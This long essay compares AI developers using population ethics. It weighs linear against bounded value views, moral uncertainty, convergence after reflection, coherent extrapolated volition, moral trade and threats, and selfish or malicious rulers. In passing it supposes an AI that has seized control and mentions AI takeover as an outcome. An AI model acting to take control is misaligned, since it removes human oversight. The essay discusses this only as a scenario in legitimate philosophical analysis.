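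The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes, but it would then have to be low enough for humanity to get near it. The result depends on how the view combines good things with bad things. One method is to value each on its own curve and add the results. Suppose that one solar system of common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to a ceiling of 1, and that bad things follow the mirror image of the same curve. If a developer fills all 10²² reachable star systems with flourishing, except for one system's worth of resources that goes to something terrible, the good counts for almost 1 and the bad for at most −0.5. Using one part in 10²² of the resources for something terrible therefore reduces the future's value to less than half the maximum.

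The other method is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the ceiling afterwards. This view is easygoing, but it has strange consequences. If a future contained a million galaxies of horror, and just enough flourishing elsewhere to make the whole exactly as good as extinction, adding one utopian solar system would make it a mostly-great future. The view may also favour extinction, because if there is no limit to how bad things can get, a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

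Forethought concludes that most plausible views are fussy. I think this shows that easygoing views have odd implications in cases that will never occur, but not that we should reject them. Someone can reasonably accept those implications if they are much surer that the common-sense utopia would be a great success than they are of any principle about adding up value across galaxies.

### Three developers

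Three hypothetical developers would each have lasting control and differ only in how much of the reachable universe they put to the best use. Whatever they do with the rest is neutral in value. The exact developer puts everything to the best use. The decent developer wants everyone to flourish but is mistaken about what flourishing is, so only 1% of resources happen to go to the best use. The indifferent developer spends almost everything on monuments to itself and gives 0.001% to a good cause.

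If *x* is the share that goes to the best use, then *v* is *x* on a linear view. For a bounded view, we can use *v* = 1 − e^(−1000*x*), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1.

| Developer | Share put to the best use | *v*, linear view | *v*, bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 1 | about 1 |
| Decent | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| Indifferent | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

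On the linear view, the large gap is between the exact developer and the decent one. On the bounded view, those two are practically the same, and the large gap is between the decent developer and the indifferent one.

How much it matters which of two developers wins is the gap between them multiplied by *a* × *L*, the chance that the AI is aligned and the lead becomes lasting control. If *a* is 0.9 and *L* is 0.5, replacing the decent developer with the exact one is worth about 0.45 on the linear view and 0.00002 on the bounded one. Replacing the indifferent developer with the decent one is worth about 0.0045 on the linear view and 0.45 on the bounded one. So two people who agree about what each developer would do could still disagree about which replacement matters more.

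The bounded view's result depends heavily on the number 1000 in the formula. With that number, a developer must put about 14 million galaxies to the best use to get halfway to the ceiling. If one solar system is enough to get halfway, as the common-sense utopia suggests, then even the indifferent developer's 0.001% comes to 10¹⁷ star systems and scores almost exactly 1, so all three developers tie. Someone who thinks value levels off this early should care a great deal about AI takeover and about developers who would do harm, but hardly at all about which of the other developers wins, provided that each leaves at least a few star systems for people to flourish in.

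### Small fractions and large differences

On the linear view, it matters whether the decent developer or the indifferent one wins, even though both miss at least 99% of the possible value. If the best feasible future contains 10³² good lives, the decent developer creates 10³⁰ and the indifferent one 10²⁷. The difference is about 10²⁰ times the number of people alive today.

The same is true of much lower scores. Suppose one developer would achieve one ten-billionth of what is possible and another would achieve two ten-billionths. Choosing the better one would add 10²² lives, more than a trillion times today's population. If these were the only two developers who could win, and an AI takeover would be worth nothing, choosing the better one would be as good as doubling the chance that the AI is aligned.

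But the choice could still be unimportant compared with other things one might do, as it could when alignment almost always fails. A reform that raised humanity's chance of a near-best future by even one in a million would be thousands of times more important than choosing between these two developers. Whether "both miss nearly everything" is a reason to ignore the choice therefore depends on what else one could do.

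MacAskill makes a related comparison between making survival more likely and making the future better if humanity survives. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent loss of control this century, and that the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if humanity succeeds. He says these numbers are close to his own views. If the best feasible future has a value of 1, removing the 20% risk would add 0.02 in expected value, while making the future ideal whenever humanity survives would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future if humanity survives from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing the risk.

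A developer only slightly better than its rivals could therefore be worth as much as perfect safety. But this holds only if the developer's control lasts and someone can tell which developer is better. MacAskill is less confident that people can improve the quality of the future than that there is room to improve it, and he considers this doubt the strongest argument against his approach.

### Average and critical-level views

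The total view implies that for any world of flourishing people, however large, a world with a sufficiently larger population would be better, even if every life in it were barely worth living. Derek Parfit first raised this "repugnant conclusion", and the article *Population Ethics* calls it the most prominent objection to the total view. On this view, a developer who filled the galaxies with barely happy people could be better than one who created fewer people with excellent lives.

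Suppose one developer would create a trillion people at welfare level 8 and another would create 100 billion people at level 10. On the total view, the first future is far better, because its total welfare is 8 trillion and the second's is 1 trillion. On the average view, a population's value is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so the second future is better, at 10 compared with 8. On a critical-level view, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above some level *c*, and a population's value is its total welfare minus *c* for each person. If *c* is 9, the first future has a value of minus 1 trillion, which is worse than creating nobody, and the second has a value of 100 billion.

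But the average has to include people and animals who exist whatever either developer does. Suppose there are *Z* of them with average welfare *c*. If a developer adds *N* people whose total welfare is *T*, the average for everyone is

(*T* + *cZ*) / (*N* + *Z*) = *c* + (*T* − *cN*) / (*N* + *Z*).

When *Z* is much larger than *N* for both developers, the denominator is almost the same for both, so the ranking depends only on *T* − *cN*, which is the critical-level formula. Tarsney and Thomas prove this result and similar ones for several other theories.

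A background population can reverse the average view's ranking without being large. In the example, 39 billion others at level 2 are enough, because the average is then about 7.77 in the crowded future and 7.76 in the sparse one. Tarsney and Thomas note that the Earth has trillions of vertebrates at any one time, so if animals count, the background is easily large enough here.

The background population may not be large enough for a developer who settles the stars. If both populations in the example were scaled up until the crowded one reached 10³², the background would have to be about 4 × 10³⁰. Even a quintillion new insects every year for four billion years would come to only 4 × 10²⁷. Getting the same result at this scale would probably require alien life, which is quite possible but hard to be sure of.

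Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a newer alternative, on which variety matters as well as welfare. The paper objects that the best future on the total view probably consists almost entirely of copies of whichever mind produces welfare with the fewest resources. On the proposed view, the first happy experiences of a given kind add a lot of value, and further near-copies add less and less.

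A toy version of the theory puts nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. Each square can contribute at most 1 to the value of the world, and most experiences also add something to the squares next to their own. A developer who creates only one kind can score at most 6, however many copies they make, while one who creates all nine can get close to 9. A monoculture that narrowly beats a varied civilisation on the total view can therefore be much worse on this theory. The author admits that the theory has some hard-to-accept implications for some very bad worlds.

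### Uncertainty between theories

All of these theories have implausible consequences, so it would be strange to be certain of any of them. Acting on whichever theory seems most likely is risky when there are many. If the most likely theory has only a 10% chance of being right, we might choose a developer that we are 90% sure is much worse.

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, the philosophers Greaves and Ord explore a different method, which treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. It multiplies an option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then ranks options by the sum. They show that as the number of possible future people grows, this ranking comes to match that of the total view or a critical-level view. This happens even if those views are unlikely to be true, because the amount at stake under them keeps growing, while the amount at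 stake under the other theories Greaves and Ord consider does not.

One of their examples closely resembles a choice between a careful developer and one with slightly better products. Everyone alive gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 7 billion people in each century, the benefit on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss on a person-affecting view. Someone who thinks the total view is even a fiftieth as likely as the person-affecting one should accept the trade.

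That calculation assumes that an extra year of happy life for someone alive today is worth the same on both theories. A common measure like this is harder to find for linear and bounded views. Suppose you think the two views in the table are equally likely to be right. If you score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on both, the average scores are 1 for the exact developer, 0.505 for the decent one and 0.005 for the indifferent one. The gap between the exact and decent developers is then almost the same as the gap between the decent and indifferent ones, so the two choices matter about equally.

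But you could instead assume that the two views agree about the value of the first small amount of good. Value at first rises 1,000 times as steeply on the bounded view as on the linear one, so you have to multiply all the linear scores by 1,000. The average scores are then about 500, 5.5 and 0.01. Replacing the decent developer with the exact one is now about 90 times as important as replacing the indifferent developer with the decent one. The linear view now largely determines the comparison, although you still think it only 50% likely.

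Forethought gives a reason to reject the 0-to-1 method. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, this discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in decisions about small, familiar quantities of good by a factor of over a billion, which seems absurd. The essay finds that, on the methods it prefers, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on linear views than on bounded ones.

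It also shows how much the ranking of developers depends on the method used to compare moral theories. Suppose a modest developer offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious one offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On the 0-to-1 method, the modest developer is much better. If one adjusts the theories so that their values are equally spread out, the modest developer is only slightly better. If one compares the theories in pairs, looking for outcomes on which they seem to agree, the ambitious developer is much better.

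There are ways to resist letting linear views dominate the decision. In a footnote, MacAskill mentions the argument that, before learning what the universe was like, a supporter of an unbounded view would want the most influence in worlds where far more value could be created than in ours, so such a view should have little influence here. One can also reject the method itself. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with that reaction, partly because their method has its own version of the repugnant conclusion. Still, being unsure about ethics doesn't necessarily make one's choice of developer more moderate, and it can make one act almost exactly like someone who is sure of a linear view.

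### Objections to measuring futures against the best one

Many people will find this way of measuring the future absurd. On a linear view, the common-sense utopia around one star is worth at most about one part in 10²², which seems to make it little better than an empty universe. Part of the answer is that a small share of something huge can still be a lot. The world's total wealth is about $400 trillion, so someone with a ten-thousandth of it has $40 billion. The happiness in the common-sense utopia would also be just as real even if a better future had been possible.

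But this doesn't answer the objection that a linear view ranks a tiny chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed utopia. MacAskill replies that one can accept this as a claim about which prospect is better and still hold that it is wrong to take such gambles. He concedes that the claim about value still seems intuitively wrong. The reply also makes the scale less useful, because if a separate rule determines which risks are acceptable, we can no longer work out from two developers' *v* alone how much risk to take for the better one.

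Some futures may also not be comparable. Suppose one developer would fill the galaxies with monasteries and another with explorers. You might think that neither future is better. But if they were exactly equal, one extra happy monk would make the monastic future better, which also seems wrong. The scale requires that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equal, which MacAskill calls a "very substantive assumption".

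Some comparisons would still be possible without it. Both of these futures are clearly better than extinction, and much better than a world in which a tyrant tortures everyone. One could give each developer a range of values instead of a single number, and call one developer better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. The question of who should win would then have a clear answer for some pairs of developers but none for others.

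Nobody knows how good the best feasible future would be, so nobody can say what fraction of it a developer would achieve. But this uncertainty doesn't change how developers compare with one another. If the best future were 1,000 times better than we thought, we would have to divide every developer's score by 1,000, and a developer who had seemed twice as good as another would still be twice as good. The error would matter mainly when we compared a linear view with a bounded one, or the choice of developer with some other way of reaching the best future.

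Finally, who wins could matter even if the best futures are a narrow target, because a developer might hit it by trying. Forethought calls the target narrow on the assumption that nobody is making a serious effort to hit it. MacAskill's book-length series points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. A developer with lasting control and a superintelligence to advise it could make that kind of effort. If every developer would do so and settle on the same target, or could reach it by trading with others, it would matter much less who won. If only one would, then on a linear view that developer could be worth more than all the rest together.

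## Whether different developers would end up with the same values

Two developers who disagree about almost everything today can still create the same future if each would think carefully after winning, with a superintelligence to advise it, and both would settle on the same plan. In that case *v* is the same for both, so *a* × *L* × (*v*₁ − *v*₂) is zero. Their present opinions would make no difference, but how careful they are would still matter.

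Only a narrow range of futures rates highly on linear views, so the two plans have to match very closely by those standards. Developers might reach such a match by reflecting on their values, or by building an AI that acts on humanity's wishes instead of the developers' own. Alternatively, they might keep their different values and trade with each other.

### Patience and altruism

The future might go well because people look after their own interests and bargain with one another, or because altruists set out to make it good. In *Why might the future be good?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues that these altruists will create most of the value even if they control only 1% of the resources. Selfish people have little reason to create as many new people as they could or to make sure new minds are happy, and they might fill the galaxies with machines that feel nothing.

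Christiano also expects altruists to gain influence. He argues that evolution need not reward selfishness, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. This was hard to see in the past because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and values don't copy reliably. Children form their own values, and new staff slowly pull a charitable foundation back towards ordinary opinion. Machines could plan further ahead and pass on their values exactly. Competition would then reward patience, much as patient investors end up with most of the money, and he says the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

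He thinks that such long-term wishes are mostly benign. Hardly anyone wants a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, and wanting one's own group to flourish is not so different from wanting people to flourish. Judging by his own values, he guesses that a future based on a mixture of humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one based on his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

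A factor of 10 is still a large difference. If a future governed by Christiano's values had a *v* of 1, the mixture would have a *v* of 0.1. His estimate also assumes that many people bargain successfully, after a long period in which patient people have gained influence relative to impatient ones. A first developer with lasting control could end that competition almost immediately. Christiano conceded in a reply to a reader that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he had not addressed this.

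Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes each step of the argument. It uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, in which the share *x* of the population that belongs to a group changes at the rate

*x* × (*f* − *f̄*),

where *f* is how fast the group spreads and *f̄* is the average for everyone. Suppose 1% of people are altruists who care about the long term and share Christiano's values. If they spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, and everyone else at a rate of 1, they make up about 10% of the population after five years and 60% after ten. So far, Christiano is right.

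But Nazis and religious extremists care about the long term too. Crawford adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share now peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics are already about half the population, and then falls. These rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever. But altruists are also unlikely to keep outgrowing every fanatical group. Fanaticism tends to spread fastest when people are frightened and uncertain, which they may well be when superintelligence arrives.

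Crawford's point about hesitation matters more for the choice of first developer. Altruists who think about the long term have stronger reasons than other people to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, because they see more of what could go wrong and doubt that their present values are correct. Someone with purely short-term aims can reshape the far future without meaning to. A race to superintelligence probably rewards haste, even if a thousand years of later competition would reward patience.

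### What reflection could achieve

The winner's starting values might not matter if a superintelligent adviser would correct them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that most people with power are unlikely to both come to understand what makes the future good and want to act on it. If they did, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that "a surprising number of readers" of their drafts believed this.

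To give up their own goals for better ones, a dictator would need an unusual motivation, which is to want, at least in part, to do whatever is best. Philosophers call this caring about the good *de dicto*. Suppose Alice spends her life helping the poor. If she would switch to something else on learning that it did more good, she has this motivation. If she would carry on regardless, she cares about the poor but not about the good as such. Similarly, a developer that only wants to cure diseases, however generous it is, won't change course when its AI explains that something else is far more important.

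People already agree about many good things, but this is weak evidence that they would agree after long reflection. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both build hospitals. But given the technology to redesign minds, the first might put everyone into a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left. Forethought compares these two to people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

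Some of today's moral agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Nobody could put such pressure on a developer with lasting control. Moral progress has also depended on victims who protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude, even if it is wrong. The developer would have to notice such wrongs without any protest from the victims.

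Superintelligent advice would certainly help people reflect on their values. Each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and a ruler could choose AIs in the same way. People may also ignore the results. For example, even if you suspected that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

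Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask what follows from different theories of what morality is. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so everyone could in principle discover the same ones. But these facts may seem alien to us, and they may require things that nobody wants to do. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives you some motive to avoid it. If they are right, a ruler who dislikes where an argument is heading may refuse to hear the rest, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that you can hold a moral belief without any motive to act on it, in which case a ruler could learn the whole moral truth and do nothing about it.

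If moral realism is false, developers may have difficulty agreeing on values. The essay concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own preferences, or on those they would have after ideal reflection. Suppose two people reflect and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. They still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, including many that no human has ever had, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. With no facts to guide them, the essay says, they are like two people trying to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They may also reflect differently, for example if one trusts her intuitions and the other gives them up for a simpler theory.

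This argument depends heavily on a fussy view of value, and an easygoing view requires far less agreement. The argument about realism shows how a ruler could avoid the truth, but not that most rulers would. A ruler who sincerely wants to do whatever is best, and who lets AI advisers challenge its deepest beliefs, might well succeed.

That would be another reason to care more about a developer's habits of thought than about its current opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open-minded developer has a 30% chance of finding the best future and acting on it, a complacent one has a 2% chance, and the future is worth 0.01 if either fails. *v* is then about 0.31 for the open-minded developer and 0.03 for the complacent one, even if they hold the same political views today.

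Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to defend the common view that humans would converge with one another after reflection but aliens and AIs would not converge with humans. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow set of values, so if humans did converge, something about the world itself must have caused it, such as better arguments for the correct view. Those arguments might persuade other minds too, including an AI that had seized control. If that AI came to want good things, *u* would rise, and it would matter less who won and whether the AI obeyed. If nobody converges, someone with a linear view should expect almost any developer but themselves to waste nearly everything, which can look like an argument for seeking power.

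### An AI that acts on humanity's wishes

A developer could also try to leave its own values out of the design. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but in an obvious sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition.

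The proposal extends this from one man and one missing fact to the whole of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. This differs from a majority vote because a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI should fail safely instead of guessing. The AI would replace itself if people's extrapolated wish was for a different system, and shut down if their wish was for no such AI.

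Yudkowsky thought that the programmers were ordinary people who didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and that they shouldn't even write in a list of basic rights. He said that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote the AI. His first answer was that they would probably fail at the engineering and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. This would be just as fatal as the tiny smiley faces that a careless but well-meaning researcher might produce, and the researcher is far more likely to build the AI first.

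In his second answer, Yudkowsky assumes that the terrorists are brilliant engineers who are also humble enough to fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would refuse to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that would still correct errors he can't see. They would tell him to rely on what he would want if he knew more and thought faster, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They then follow this advice themselves, because they too may be making mistakes. They expect an enlightened humanity to embrace Islam. Yudkowsky presumably doesn't, but he and they would build the same machine, so neither has a motive to fight the other for control.

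The argument doesn't apply to everyone, though. Yudkowsky excludes projects run by people like "Dennis", who thinks he should own the world, and projects that aren't cautious enough to suspect they might be wrong. He also said he didn't know whether the rest would have anything left to fight over. The terrorists in his story have terrible values but are modest about them. Neither a sadist nor a leader who is certain of being right has a reason to take their advice.

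Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, says that serious alignment researchers often claim that if they do their job correctly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job". Soares guesses that an AI that extrapolated only his wishes would act almost exactly like one that extrapolated everyone's, perhaps because he would want to hand the decision to everyone. His guess is plausible for someone who already cares a lot about fairness, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a dictator. One commenter objected that no procedure is neutral, because there are many ways to extrapolate people's wishes and anyone who picks one is relying on their own values. The commenter thought this was perfectly all right, as long as people admitted it.

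Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Somebody has to decide whose wishes count, how far into the future to extrapolate them, and what to do about babies, whose wishes on their own might never lead them to become human adults. He would begin with everyone now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

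If the outcome was unacceptable, he would allow the programmers about three attempts with different designs. He counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because log₂ 3 is about 1.6. By the same measure, a developer that secretly tried a thousand versions and kept its favourite would have about 10 bits of influence, and could still tell everyone that the result was the will of humanity.

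Even if every developer built the same system, the result might be bad. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might turn out to be kind after extrapolation, and that the other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He called this a real possibility but refused to forbid it in the design, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. In that case, all the developers who followed the design would have the same low *v*, and one that departed from it by banning torture would be better than any of them.

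Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, raised more practical problems. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's paper.) A prediction of the future is a range of possibilities, and there may be no single wish that holds across all of them. If the AI then gave up, nothing would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence with different aims. Hibbard also expected the American government to take over any small group that seemed close to success, so the Pentagon might end up as the developer. The developer's identity would then still matter.

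Yudkowsky still likes the idea but thinks this is the wrong time to argue about it. In *Aligned to whom?*, a 2025 page on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that superintelligence is "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". If developers ever learned to choose an AI's goals, the two would recommend extrapolating the wishes of all living humans. They call this the obvious choice for people who disagree about everything else, without claiming that it is ideal. Animals and other beings would count to the extent that living people care about them, or would care if they knew more.

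They also warn against any plan that treats superintelligence as a prize, because countries would race to win it. Developers could remove the prize by all promising to build the same system for everyone, but only if they believed each other. Each would have to trust its rivals to give up control of the future when nobody could force them to.

### Moral trade

People with different values can also make moral trades, which are exchanges that both parties think improve the world by their own moral views. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter.

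The gains from trade could be enormous once people are dividing up galaxies. Suppose most people want the common-sense utopia and a small minority want the greatest possible total welfare. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other galaxy within reach. The minority would lose about one part in 20 billion of what it wanted, and the majority would lose almost nothing it cared about. Forethought considers partial agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future. Mainly because of arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of the value of the future, if humanity survives, from below 1% of the best possible to between 5% and 10%.

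The trade works because the majority is easy to satisfy. Two groups with linear views have much less to gain from trading. If each controls half the galaxies and they don't trade, each gets half of the most value it could get, so even a perfect trade can only double it. To come close to that, they would need a single use of the galaxies that was nearly ideal for both. A group that wants bliss and a group that wants wisdom might fill the galaxies with people who are both blissful and wise. But if very simple minds produce the most bliss for the resources used, a compromise might gain the two groups little.

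Groups with similar values may even find it harder to trade. Two people who each want to devote every galaxy to worshipping a different god have little to offer each other, and either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist.

Trade between people with linear views can achieve much more if many of them share a weak common goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person most wants simulated copies of themselves, but also values happy, flourishing civilisations in anyone's galaxy a thousandth as much. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, and so is a thousand times better off.

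But each person would do even better by making copies while the other 999,999 contributed. The essay considers voluntary contracts to prevent this but doesn't find a reliable one. A clever enough cheat might even alter their own mind to stop caring about the common goal, and then honestly decline to contribute. The essay tentatively favours the ordinary solution, a government that can tax people.

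### Threats

If groups can make binding promises, they can also make binding threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he agrees, the galaxies go to purposes he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, the world is worse by his values than if Alice had never existed. People with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of what they own to people with fewer scruples.

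Carrying out even a small number of threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats, and each unit of bad counts 100 times as much as a unit of good. The total value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. Forethought thinks that if people carry out some threats, a mostly great future is likely only on a bounded view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the upper limit on value, and that doesn't give the bad much extra weight. If something prevents such threats, trade probably falls short of a mostly great future only on linear views.

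Nobody knows how likely this is. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't looked into threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because just learning about it can make threats more likely.

Threats are mainly a danger when several groups share power, because a ruler with lasting control has no rival that could carry out a threat on this scale. In the formula, trade raises *s*, the value of a shared future, and threats lower it. Someone very worried about threats could reasonably prefer a decent developer's permanent rule to a shared future that would otherwise be better.

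### Why a single ruler trades so little

A ruler with lasting control can take what it wants without trading for it. Fewer moral views would also be held by people with anything to trade. Suppose one person in a thousand would, after reflection, find the correct moral view and act on it. A single ruler chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being such a person. If 1,000 people chosen at random share power, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is, and that person could gain a great deal through trade if the others are easy to satisfy.

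The million galaxy owners gained so much because each person's contribution came with 999,999 others. A sole ruler with the same preferences who contributed would give up copies of itself and get only its own contribution in return, which it values a thousandth as much as the copies. Forethought gives a similar example with $100 trillion and people who also need some basic comforts. A sole ruler spends $400 on comforts and everything else on copies. If 10 billion people share the money equally, they spend $99 trillion on the common good if they can coordinate and nothing if they can't, so spreading power widely isn't enough by itself to fund the common good.

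These results depend on people wanting ever more copies of themselves. If selfish desires have a limit, a dictator might satisfy its own with a small share of its resources and then devote more to the common good than 10 billion people who each had desires to satisfy first. Neither coordination nor the spread of power matters for people who give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good it does. A dictator might also think that many similar decision-makers exist elsewhere in the universe, and that its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. It would then have a reason to fund things that all of them value. This reasoning could in principle persuade even a very selfish ruler, but only one with an unusual theory of rational choice.

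*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that people worry too much about who gets resources first. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to whoever can make the most valuable use of a resource, and if they hoard it, other people invent substitutes. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

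This is a good answer to the fear that the first company to reach a distant galaxy will decide forever what happens there, as long as the company has to obey a government. A developer with lasting control would not have to obey one. Markets also move resources to whoever will pay the most, and that may be someone who wants to build monuments. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth and welfare can diverge, but they rely on taxes and democratic decisions to correct this, and a ruler could abolish both.

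A minority that wants most of the galaxies may therefore do best to bargain before anyone has won. Forethought pointed out in a 2025 essay that people who are not yet rich might give up their claims to distant resources in return for fairly small benefits now. Once they have every comfort, distant galaxies may be the main thing they still want. A developer that needs allies also has a reason to make promises, but those promises are worth little unless something can enforce them after the developer wins.

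## Selfish and malicious developers

A developer with lasting control could waste nearly all the value in the universe and still be pleasant to live under. But people who dread a particular company or government building superintelligence first usually fear something nastier, such as a ruler who keeps everything for itself or sends its critics to camps.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that these fears apply to a world where resources are scarce and rulers are vulnerable. He thinks Xi Jinping put the Uighurs in camps because he was afraid they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence, so its owner would have no reason for camps. Joe Biden might over-regulate small businesses, but nobody would need a small business once they could ask an AI to build them a private paradise, and there would be enough star systems for everyone.

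Alexander therefore thinks almost any ruler would do, as long as it isn't "actively a sadist". It could let people enjoy the technology and add a few simple rules, such as making fists pass through anyone they were about to hit. He admits that a lot depends on the exception for sadists, because the ruler needs enough decency not to ruin everything and enough sense to take good advice. But he thinks Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that standard, and that the ideologues who wouldn't are far from the leading AI projects. People would still argue about who gets the nearest stars and when anyone may have children. He would accept having such questions settled by China's National People's Congress, or under the American constitution or Meta's corporate charter, and wouldn't reduce humanity's chance of survival at all to replace one with another.

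Even an absurdly selfish ruler might provide generously for everyone alive today, because giving each of the world's 8 billion people a star system would take less than a trillionth of the 10²² that a civilisation could reach. A generous ruler and a greedy one could then be almost equally good on a person-affecting view, but they could differ enormously on the total view, where nearly all the value depends on what happens around the other stars.

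Alexander's account of motives is less convincing. A government that wants everyone to share one creed will still want that after it becomes invulnerable. Some rulers also want things from people that wealth can't replace. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought, one commenter suggested that once people have met their physical needs, most of what they want concerns other people. They might want unconditional love, or to have everyone cower in fear. Another replied that AIs could be funnier, braver and more attractive than any human, so an uncaring dictator might replace everyone. An emperor who didn't enjoy people's pain but demanded constant worship from billions of them would pass Alexander's test and could still make their lives miserable.

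### Whether selfish wants run out

A selfish ruler might even do a great deal of good, because one person can enjoy only so much. A tenth mansion adds less to its owner's life than the first did, but saving a tenth life is as good as saving the first. As Forethought explains in *Convergence and Compromise*, someone with even a weak wish to do good might therefore spend almost all their wealth on it once they were rich enough.

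Suppose a ruler gets ln(*c*) units of satisfaction from spending *c* dollars on itself, and *g*/1,000,000 units from spending *g* dollars on others. An extra dollar spent on itself brings 1/*c* units, which is more than the one millionth of a unit it would get from spending that dollar on others until *c* reaches 1 million. The ruler therefore keeps the first million dollars and gives away the rest. If it has $2 million, it gives away half, and if it has $1 trillion, it gives away 99.9999%.

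But this works only if the wish to help weakens more slowly than the wish for luxury as spending grows. If both kinds of satisfaction grew with the logarithm of spending, the ruler would give away the same share however rich it became. Some selfish wants may not weaken at all. Forethought gives the examples of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies as others collect coins, and someone who wants ever more shrines to their own image. Two rivals might each want bigger works of art than the other, and no amount of wealth can satisfy both. A ruler could also spend its spare wealth on an ideology instead of on what is actually good.

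Today's billionaires provide some evidence. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income, although they could already afford every ordinary comfort. Forethought also reports that richer people give a barely larger share than poorer people, and in rich countries they may give a smaller one.

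Forethought treats this as weak evidence, which seems right. Some billionaires intend to leave most of their money to charity when they die. Billionaires also have rivals, and may keep their wealth for the power it brings, which a ruler with lasting control would already have. But future technology will offer far more ways to spend money on oneself, including extra centuries of life.

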